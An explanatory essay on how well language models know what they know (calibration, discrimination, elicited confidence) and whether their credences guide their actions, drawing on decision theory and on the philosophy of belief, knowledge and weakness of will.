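# Does a model that knows what it knows act rationally? Knowledge, belief and behaviour in AI systems

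## What does it mean for a model to know what it knows?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it answers a question by producing tokens one after another. Many models can also estimate how likely their answer is to be right, and these estimates are often informative. Researchers call this a model "knowing what it knows". Whether a model acts on its estimates is a separate question, which few people had tested until recently.

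Suppose a model answers a trivia question with a confidence near zero. In a separate conversation, it gets the same question along with a search tool, which according to the prompt returns reliably correct answers, and an instruction to search if it is unsure. It answers without searching. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models frequently do this. The estimate may still be accurate, since a confidence near zero is correct for an answer that is almost certainly false. In that case the fault, if there is one, is in how the model gets from the estimate to the choice.

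Decision theorists would describe this oddity in terms of utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the chooser. If a right answer has more utility than a wrong one, and searching loses less utility than the difference, a chooser with near-zero confidence does better to search. So a model that answers without searching either does not weigh the outcomes this way or does not base its choice on the near-zero figure. That figure is an elicited confidence, which researchers obtained from the model by some method and read as its credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. That reading is disputed. We can call the mismatch between a model's choices and its credences the belief-action gap (Pal and colleagues write "action-belief gap"). What would have to be true for a model's self-knowledge to produce rational action, and is it true?

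The question was less urgent when models only gave answers, because a person could weigh an answer before acting on it. In machine learning, an agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that such agents now act on model output that no human reads. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) observe in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that when a failed attempt is expensive, a model needs to recognise in advance which tasks it should not attempt.

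### Three senses of "knows"

One of the trivia questions in the search experiment asks which beverage Pope Clement VIII recognised as a Christian drink. A model that reliably produces "coffee" has the fact. It has a suitable credence in the fact if it gives "the drink was coffee" a probability that fits its evidence, say 0.9, and divides the rest among tea, wine and so on. It has a suitable credence about its own answers if it gives an appropriate probability to "the answer I would give to this question is correct", which is a proposition about the model as well as the pope.

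Once a model has answered "coffee", its credence that its answer is right should match its credence that the drink was coffee, because the two claims are then true or false together. Before it answers, the two credences can differ. A person may be sure they can name the capital of Australia a moment before the name comes to mind, and a model might likewise estimate its chances on a question without having a particular answer to assess. A suitable credence also doesn't require knowing the fact. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads is exactly right, although nobody knows how it will land. In machine learning, "knowing what it knows" usually means having suitable credences about one's own answers, and there are standard tests for it.

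### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches frequency: of the answers to which it gives 70%, 70% are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

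ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

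Here are three invented models, each of which answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Invented model | Confidence and results | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 on all ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Inflated | 0.9 on five (5 right), 0.8 on five (1 right) | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.265 |
| Graded | 0.8 on five (4 right), 0.4 on five (2 right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

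The inflated model gets every answer in the upper bin right at a confidence of 0.9, a gap of 0.1, and one in five right in the lower bin at 0.8, a gap of 0.6. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. For the AUROC, the six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 pairs. The five right answers at 0.9 have higher confidence than all four wrong ones, which contributes 20, and the right answer at 0.8 ties with all four, which adds 2 because each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92.

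The constant model has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which questions to look up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by reporting its overall accuracy every time, and that ECE also depends on how one draws the bins. The inflated model is poorly calibrated, but this can be corrected because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with a record of its past results can read its 0.9 as 1.0 and its 0.8 as 0.2, which makes it calibrated without losing that separation. Relabelling can't help the constant model in this way, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

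### Three ways to get a number out of a model

A model's confidence must be measured before it can be scored. The most direct way is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to its answer tokens (software reports their logarithms, hence "log-probabilities"). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" serves as the confidence in option B. This is harder with longer answers, because the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore get very different probabilities, although they give the same answer. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compute P(T) / (P(T) + P(F)), where P(T) and P(F) are the probabilities of the replies "true" and "false".

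Repeated sampling needs no access to token probabilities. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question, with the model set to pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A second model judged which of the 100 agreed in meaning with the first model's main answer, and the share that agreed became the confidence. The third method, verbal confidence, asks the model to write a probability. It works with any model that can follow the instruction, including commercial ones whose makers do not expose token probabilities.

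The methods can give very different results, and which one is better calibrated varies between studies. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, the average ECE was 0.428 for log-probabilities, 0.127 for verbal confidence and 0.117 for sampling (though they did not sample from the closed models, so the averages cover somewhat different sets of models). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the reverse order for four models, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for verbal confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for log-probabilities. Verbal confidence also discriminated less well, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. The ECE comparison favours log-probabilities because the experimenters had already recalibrated them. When they recalibrated verbal confidence in a similar way, its ECE fell to 0.032 or less. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026),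 average verbal confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same questions.

The methods measure different things, so it would be surprising if they agreed. Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so a model that gives the same false answer a hundred times gets a confidence of 1. Verbal confidence is text like any other, and it depends both on whatever the model registers about its uncertainty and on how it has learned to talk about uncertainty. A claim that a model "is 80% confident" is therefore incomplete without the method used to get that figure.

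Researchers can also bypass a model's output and examine its activations, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes a text. They can train a probe, a small classifier, to read information from these activations. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used activations to predict whether agents would complete programming and database tasks, and these predictions outperformed baselines drawn from the generated output. Their models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

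### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, popularised the phrase "know what they know". In it, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the large ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

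*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also tests whether models can judge their own answers. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "true" when the prompt shows it a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It improved when the prompt contained twenty examples and, on short-answer tasks, when the model saw several of its other attempts at the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were then much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

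A model estimates P(IK), the "probability that I know", before it gives any answer. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and counted the right ones. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set, then trained the model to predict the label through an extra output. It did this well on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. On types of task left out of this training, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 on arithmetic to 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on story completion, and calibration carried over poorly. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a source containing the answer, and merely remembering which topics are hard would not explain that rise.

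Kadavath and colleagues noticed an ambiguity in their own result. A model that predicts its success might be estimating how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether it can answer the question itself. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's. The effect was small, and the ambiguity remains.

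### How well calibrated are current models?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The evidence on calibration comes from outside groups, and the results vary considerably with the kind of model, the method and the difficulty of the task.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled answers from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them to be. The paper proposes that this happens because a miscalibrated model could easily improve its predictions. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on questions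 where that answer is right 60% of the time. It could predict text better by shifting some of that probability to other answers, and training tends to produce such improvements. But the model can make this shift only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

Post-training and chain of thought both disrupt this. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, often by rewarding preferred responses. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and it causes trouble because a model can't easily predict its answer before working through the problem. Nearly every model that people use has had post-training, and many reason at length.

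Results on stated confidence are more favourable to reasoning. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that their stated confidence averaged 88% while 79% of their answers were right. In one test, a model guesses a person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth, which the researchers could check against life tables. Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. This does not contradict the finding about chain of thought, which concerned the spread of sampled answers. Reasoning may well make that spread a worse measure of confidence while making the stated number a better one.

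The same study found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, as psychologists have long found in people. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will fall too little when questions get harder. How overconfident a model appears therefore depends partly on how hard the test is.

Some newer models match a person's overall score for stated confidence, but that score also depends on how many answers are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini was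 right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.143. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, and stating 70.5% throughout would have scored about 0.208. To reach 0.105 with fewer right answers, the volunteer must have been considerably better than Gemini at telling which answers were right. This was only one person, and another might have done worse.

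Estimates of success at longer tasks are much poorer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended P(IK) to "the probability that I succeed" and tested it on 100 software-repair tasks. A second instance of each model reviewed the finished repair and estimated the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 35%, 22% and 27% of their repairs succeeded. Some overconfidence is to be expected on tasks this hard. A more serious problem is that the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to chance. A standard statistical correction reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.01, but the corrected model resembles the constant one in the table because its estimates barely separate successes from failures. Barkan and colleagues found somewhat better results on short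 programming tasks, where they asked for the estimate before the attempt. Every model was overconfident, but most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from the others at better than chance.

Calibration and discrimination differ most sharply in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly posed, leaving 87. The model's estimates implied about 54 solutions, but it found 9. Its average stated chance was 0.617, its success rate was 0.103 and its ECE was 0.513. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It solved about 5% of the problems to which it gave a 50–59% chance, and three of the eight to which it gave an 80–89% chance. This pattern matches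 the inflated model in the table. The design probably exaggerates the inflation, because selecting only problems with high estimates favours estimates that are too high.

These figures don't show whether a model's confidence is about itself in particular. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, addressed this ambiguity, which Kadavath and colleagues had left open, by asking 20 models whether they could answer questions from six sets, yes or no. On factual questions, the models largely shared one ordering from easy to hard and differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no. When one model said yes and another no, the one that said yes was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for their overall accuracy. Mathematics was an apparent exception, because reasoning models were working out the problem before they replied. A yes-or-no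 answer is a coarse measure and might miss finer self-knowledge. But if the result holds, much of what passes for a model's knowledge of itself is knowledge of which questions are hard for language models in general. That would be a poor guide to which of two models should take a question, but it could be enough for deciding whether to use a search tool, as long as the questions that are hard for models in general are also the ones that this model gets wrong.

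## Why should belief guide action?

A model that puts its chance of being right near zero and then answers without searching seems to ignore its own estimate. How serious this is depends on how belief relates to action. On one view, the constitutive reading, part of having a belief is being disposed to act in certain ways. On another, the normative reading, a belief is a separate state that should guide action but sometimes doesn't. Philosophers and economists developed both views with people in mind.

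### Belief as a disposition to act

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave the constitutive reading its classic form in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He doubted that the strength of a feeling could measure belief, because people's strongest beliefs often come with no feeling. He proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it.

His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one of the roads is probably right. Someone who can tell him the way is standing some distance off across the fields. The surer the traveller is, the less far he will walk to ask, so the greatest distance he would walk is a measure of his confidence. Let r be the value to him of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, f(d) the cost of walking a distance d to ask, and p his degree of belief that he has picked the right road. At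 the greatest distance he would go, asking and guessing are equally good:

r − f(d) = p × r + (1 − p) × w, so p = 1 − f(d) ÷ (r − w)

If reaching the right place is worth 10 more to the traveller than reaching the wrong one, and the longest detour he would make to ask the way would leave him 2 worse off, his degree of belief that he is going the right way is 0.8. By this measure, a traveller who will not take three steps to ask has a degree of belief close to 1, whatever he says about his confidence. The same is true of the model that declines to search, provided that it prefers right answers to wrong ones and searching takes little effort.

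Ramsey thought that betting odds were a sound way to measure belief in principle, but a rough one. A second thousand pounds matters less to most people than the first, and some people enjoy betting while others hate it. So he built a scale of value and a scale of belief together, using only preferences. The method starts with a proposition that a person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as "this coin will land heads". The person can have a holiday if it is true and nothing if it is false, or the reverse. If they want the holiday but don't mind which offer they get, their degree of belief in heads is one half, since otherwise they would choose the offer that gives them the holiday on the likelier outcome. Something that the person likes exactly as much as this even gamble must have a value halfway between nothing and the holiday, and repeating this step fills in the rest of the scale.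 The scale can then be used to measure any other degree of belief. Suppose nothing counts as 0 and the holiday as 100. If the person likes a sure prize worth 70 exactly as much as a gamble that gives them the holiday if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, their degree of belief in rain is 0.7.

Bradley's *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* argues that we should understand this construction as a solution to a measurement problem, and that in many ways nobody has surpassed it. One weakness is that it requires propositions that people don't care about in themselves, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a later theorem that doesn't need them.

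The measurement works only if people choose by weighting the value of possible outcomes by their degrees of belief. Ramsey knew that this was not strictly true, and compared the assumption to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although physicists know it to be false. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, he replaced the psychological reading of his theory with one on which probability is a condition of consistency for people who act to maximise expected utility. Ramsey, who founded the constitutive reading, had thus moved towards the normative one.

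### What Savage proved

The statistician Leonard Savage extended this project in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described choices in terms of states of the world, such as rain or no rain; consequences, such as getting wet; and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. His axioms require that a person can rank any two acts and that the ranking is transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The "sure-thing principle" requires that a preference between two acts depend only on the states in which the acts lead to different consequences. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would, so he should buy it without waiting for the result.

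Two more axioms separate belief from value. How much the person likes a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and their choice of which of two events to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The remaining axioms are more technical. One requires that the person can divide the world into events so improbable that changing the consequence in any one of them would not reverse a given preference.

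Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and a utility scale that is unique except for its zero point and unit. Economists often take this to justify attributing "subjective probabilities" to people based on their choices.

But the theorem shows only that a person chooses as if they had certain probabilities and values, not what produced the choices. Even the claim that there is only one set of probabilities depends on how we describe the person's values. Suppose someone's choices fit a probability of 1/2 for rain and 1/2 for dry weather. They also fit a probability of 2/3 for rain if everything the person might win is worth half as much to them when it rains, because the larger probability and the smaller value cancel out. Savage's axioms let us count prizes as worth the same in both kinds of weather,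 but the choices do not prove that the person values them that way.

The theorem also does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais posed a problem to Savage that we can describe using 100 numbered lottery tickets, one of which the chooser will draw.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
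| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets the choice between them is the same as the choice between C and D. So the sure-thing principle allows A with C, or B with D, but not A with D. Savage reported that he had felt drawn to A and D himself. On reflection he reversed one preference and concluded that he had corrected an error. He could call it an error only because he regarded the axioms as standards that people can fall short of, rather than as a description of how they choose.

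### Belief as a separate state

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), imagine a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences. He thinks it will probably rain, but no bet would reveal this belief because he does not care whether he wins. If such a monk is possible, believing something cannot simply consist in preferring some acts to others. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that the monk is still disposed to take an umbrella if he comes to want to stay dry. That reply has some force, although it defines his belief by what someone with other desires would do.

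The two readings differ on cases where someone seems to act against her beliefs. Tamar Gendler, in "Alief and Belief" (2008), discusses visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon who have paid to go out on it and say that it is safe, but tremble and hang back. On a strict constitutive reading, a visitor who behaves like this every time does not fully believe that the glass will hold, and anyone who took her at her word was wrong about what she believes. On the normative reading, she may well believe it, in which case her reluctance is irrational. Gendler attributes the trembling to a different state, an automatic and habitual response for which she coined the word "alief". The visitor also bought a ticket and stepped out, which fits the belief that the glass will hold, so even someone who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour has to decide which behaviour counts.

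Most people who hold a constitutive view think that a believer must usually act in ways that fit the belief, and that an occasional lapse is a failure of rationality. Interpretationism, which some philosophers have recently applied to language models, is one such view. On this account, to have a belief is to behave in ways that make most sense on the assumption that one has it. A single odd choice therefore proves little, but a lasting mismatch between behaviour and the supposed belief, with no other explanation, is evidence that the belief is absent.

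If belief is a separate state, the simplest reason it should guide action is that a person's credences are their estimate of how things stand, so a choice that disregards them does worse by that person's own estimate. Suppose a traveller's credence that he is on the right road is 0.1. With the values given earlier, going on without asking is worth 1 to him on average, while asking is worth 8, after deducting 2 for having to ask. Whether he would actually do worse by not asking depends on how accurate his credence is. This reasoning also assumes that he wants to arrive, which his beliefs alone could not show.

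### A Dutch book

The Dutch book argument claims to show that some degrees of belief are irrational whatever the person wants. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money for the person who accepts them, however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a proposition and 0.51 in its negation. If degrees of belief set the price at which a person will bet, this person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the proposition is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is false. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the person pays $1.02, gets back $1 and loses two cents.

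The same thing can happen when the mistake is harder to see. David Christensen opens *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) by asking whether it isn't irrational to believe P more strongly than "P or Q", which is true whenever P is. Suppose someone gives "it will rain" a probability of 0.6 and "it will rain or snow" a probability of 0.5. She buys a bet that pays a dollar if it rains for 60 cents, and sells a bet that pays a dollar if it rains or snows for 50 cents, so she starts ten cents down. If it rains, she wins a dollar and owes a dollar. If it only snows, she owes a dollar. If it does neither, neither bet pays. She loses at least ten cents in every case. In 1955 John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book out of finitely many bets against a person whose prices obey the laws of probability.

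This proof is about prices. To draw a conclusion about beliefs from it, one must add that a person's credences do set their prices, or ought to. The constitutive reading makes it true by definition that they do, but on the normative reading the claim that they ought to is an extra premise, which one can dispute. The person with two credences of 0.51 may never meet a bookmaker, or may foresee the loss and refuse the second bet. Christensen responded with a version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to bet. On his account, a credence of 0.51 commits a person to regarding a particular price as fair, and if the prices someone regards as fair add up to a guaranteed loss, something is wrong with their credences. Ramsey's intentions don't settle the matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he mentioned the vulnerability to a book only in passing, and philosophers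 still dispute what he meant to show.

Avoiding a Dutch book also does not require accurate credences. Someone who gives 0.99 to rain in the Sahara tomorrow and 0.01 to no rain is safe from one. A person with coherent credences can also avoid one while ignoring them. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.9, but she trades $1 bets on rain at $0.30 and on no rain at $0.70. Her prices add up to a dollar, so no bookmaker can be sure of profiting from her. The argument concerns only how credences (or prices) fit with each other, so it does not rule out a gap between belief and action.

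### Knowledge as the norm of action

So far we have used degrees of belief and left out knowledge, which the standard picture doesn't need. A person can know something but be too unsure to act on it, or be confident enough to act without knowing. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, object that people routinely appeal to knowledge when they criticise actions. They imagine a woman whose husband goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. If he comes home, he may fairly complain that she shouldn't have remarried without *knowing* that he had died, even though her belief was justified.

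Hawthorne and Stanley propose the Action-Knowledge Principle, under which one should treat a proposition p as a reason for acting only if one knows that p. Their Reason-Knowledge Principle adds the converse for choices that are "p-dependent", meaning that the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. For these choices, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows that p.

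Suppose you hold one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a single prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring you nothing, and you should take the cent. This reasoning is absurd, even though the probability that the ticket will lose is 0.9999. Hawthorne and Stanley's explanation is that you don't know it will lose. Expected utility theory can also explain why you shouldn't sell, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. But in a variant Hawthorne and Stanley give, someone offers five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two. Selling is now right, but "this ticket will lose" is still a bad reason to sell. The principle covers people's reasons for acting, while expected utility theory by itself evaluates only their acts.

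An obvious difficulty is that people often act sensibly on guesses. A driver at a fork who thinks the restaurant is probably on the left should turn left, even though she doesn't know it is there. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that she should turn, but deny that her proper reason is that the restaurant is on the left. Her reason can be that it is *more likely* to be on the left, or that three of the five people she asked pointed that way, both of which she can know. The difference can affect what people do. Someone who thinks rain is fairly likely takes an umbrella on her walk, while someone who believes it will rain might cancel the walk.

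This reply makes acting on a probability depend on knowing the probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* raises the doubt that a person may have a credence of 0.7 without being able to tell that it is 0.7. It would be odd if she had to work out the number before she could properly take an umbrella. The two approaches may be less opposed than they look. Jonathan Weisberg argues in *Knowledge in Action* (2013) that they become more compatible when we consider how practical reasoning works. On another proposal described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, knowledge determines which possibilities belong in a decision problem, and credences determine how much weight each one gets.

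### The surgeon who checks

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for properly relying on a belief when deciding what to do. Her counterexample to necessity is a woman who leaves her office at noon to catch the 12.20 express, having just looked it up on the railway's website. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced the timetables with last season's, which happen to list the same train. Her belief is justified but true only by luck, so most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge. It still seems entirely proper for her to rely on it. Hawthorne and Stanley generally answer such cases by saying that the person has broken the norm but has an excellent excuse. Brown replies that the woman doesn't seem to need an excuse, because nothing was wrong with her reasoning.

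In her best-known case, by contrast, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she stops to consult the notes. A puzzled student asks whether she doesn't know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but imagine if she took out the wrong one. The nurse seems right that the surgeon knows and that she should still check. If so, knowing that p is not always enough to justify acting on p.

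Expected utility theory can explain why the surgeon should check the notes. Suppose the surgeon's credence that the left kidney is the one to remove is 0.9999, that removing the wrong one would lose 1,000,000 units of utility, and that checking the notes would lose 10. Checking averts an expected loss of 100, so it is well worth doing. But Hawthorne and Stanley want a decision theory in which whatever a person knows has probability 1. If the surgeon knows that it is the left kidney, the expected loss is zero and checking is a waste of time. This is much harder to accept than the similar conclusion they draw about someone who knows that the coffee pot is off but feels anxious about it after leaving the house. They think there is something to be said for the view that he ought not to go back, though we might excuse him if he did.

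One response is to deny that the surgeon still knows. On the view that Hawthorne and Stanley have defended elsewhere, whether someone knows depends partly on what is at stake, so the surgeon knew over lunch but no longer knows once she is holding the scalpel. Brown objects that the principle was supposed to be evidence for this view of knowledge, so using the view to defend the principle is circular. Brown's second objection is that the view doesn't cover bets with low stakes and terrible odds. A woman who knows that she was born in England would be foolish to risk £3 on it to win a tiny fraction of a penny, although very little is at stake. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, avoids this objection by holding that people lose knowledge when the odds are long, even if the stakes are low. The drawback is that a person can stop knowing where she was born because somebody offers her a bet at bad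 odds.

Another reply separates the act from the character behind it. If the surgeon went ahead without looking, she would do nothing wrong on this occasion, but she would show a habit that leads to disaster on days when she only thinks she knows. Brown finds a tension in this reply, because if such days could easily happen, it is doubtful that the surgeon knows today. If they are very rare, the habit isn't obviously a bad one, since people who cross a road when it looks clear also run a small risk of disaster.

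Weatherson answers the objection in *Inquiry*, a chapter of the same book, by accepting that people can sensibly inquire into what they already know. He asks how someone would check whether their kitchen scales still work. They could weigh some coffee, read 24 grams, and reason that because the scales are excellent, the coffee must weigh 24 grams, so the scales are accurate. This is useless because they would reach the same conclusion with broken scales. Comparing the result with a second set of scales is a real check, even if that set is less accurate. Checking something means setting aside part of what one knows and using a method that would reveal an error. Weatherson adds that a simple rule, such as always making sure that the door is locked, may work better than deciding each time whether one needs to. Both points apply to the surgeon. She can know that it is the left kidney and still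 have good reason not to rely on that knowledge, and the hospital has good reason to require her to look.

This seems the most plausible reply, because it doesn't require us to say that the surgeon has forgotten anything or that the nurse is confused. But it weakens the link between knowledge and action. If there can be good reasons not to use what one knows, then knowing that p doesn't by itself settle whether to act on p. Brown concludes that the standard for relying on a belief varies with the situation, and is sometimes lower than knowledge and sometimes higher.

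### Knowing that one knows

Perhaps the surgeon knows which kidney it is but does not know that she knows. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the modern logic of knowledge, held in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) that this is impossible. He accepted the KK principle, on which whoever knows that p also knows that they know that p. This is a stricter condition than a model's "knowing what it knows", which requires only suitable credences about its own answers. If KK were true, people who had the knowledge to act on would always be in a position to tell that they had it.

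Timothy Williamson argued against KK in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). His example is Mr Magoo, who looks out of a window at a distant tree. His eyesight is limited, and he can't judge the height of the tree to the nearest inch. The tree is in fact 666 inches tall. The argument goes like this:

1. Because Magoo's eyesight is imprecise, he cannot know that the tree is not, say, 600 inches tall if it is really 601. More generally, if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall. Magoo has thought about his eyesight, and he knows this general fact.
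2. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, since he can see it.
3. By KK, he knows that he knows this.
4. By step 1, he also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would *not* know that it is not 0 inches tall.
5. Putting 3 and 4 together, he can deduce that the tree is not 1 inch tall. Assume that he knows whatever he deduces from things he knows. Then he knows that it is not 1 inch tall.
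6. The same reasoning takes him from 1 inch to 2, from 2 to 3, and in the end to 666. So he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall.

But the tree *is* 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false, so one of the assumptions must be false. Williamson thinks that the fact about Magoo's eyesight is undeniable and that deduction from known premises preserves knowledge, so he rejects KK. Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco, have since defended KK. They have to reject one of the other assumptions, usually the one about Magoo's eyesight. Others are wary of the assumption about deduction, because a small risk of error in each of several hundred steps could add up to a large one.

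Williamson generalised the point. He calls a condition luminous if a person is in a position to know that it obtains whenever it does, and he argues that hardly any condition is luminous, and that even feeling cold and having a given credence are not. Hawthorne and Stanley use this to defend their theory. They say that when a person knows something without being able to know that she knows it, our intuitions about what she should do become hazy and shouldn't count against the theory. Brown answers that Williamson's reasoning applies to borderline cases. A surgeon who has examined the patient carefully and seen the test results is not a borderline case of someone who knows, and the intuition that she should check is not hazy.

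Appealing to second-order knowledge would not save the principle anyway. Brown points out that there is always some bet a person should refuse, even if she knows that she knows the answer. The nurse could say the same thing if the surgeon knew that she knew which kidney it was.

Awareness of one's *ignorance* makes a clearer difference. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. We may excuse him if he had every reason to think that he knew, but not if he knew that he didn't, even if the needle turns out to be clean. So self-knowledge affects how much we blame someone for an act. It does not guarantee that they will act well, since in the second case the doctor was aware of his ignorance and used the needle anyway.

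### Weakness of will

People also act against their own conclusions about what to do. Donald Davidson's "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) defines a weak-willed, or "incontinent", action as one that a person does intentionally while believing that he could do something else instead and judging that, all things considered, the other thing would be better. Such an action need not involve giving in to pleasure. In Davidson's example, a man who has just relaxed in bed realises that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better to stay where he is, because one night without brushing will do his teeth no harm and getting up may spoil his sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

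People sometimes intentionally act against their better judgement. This is puzzling because two principles that Davidson found hard to deny together seem to entail that nobody ever does. The first is that if a person wants to do one thing more than another and believes he is free to do either, he will do the one he wants more if he does either intentionally. The second is that if he judges it better to do one thing than another, he wants to do it more.

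Davidson resolves this by distinguishing two judgements. "All things considered, staying in bed is better" is relative to a body of reasons, much as "given these clouds, rain is likely" is relative to some evidence. It does not entail the unconditional judgement "staying in bed is better", and Davidson ties only the unconditional judgement to wanting and acting. The man in bed concludes that his reasons, taken together, favour staying, but he judges unconditionally that getting up is better. These judgements are consistent, but he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that one should perform the action one judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

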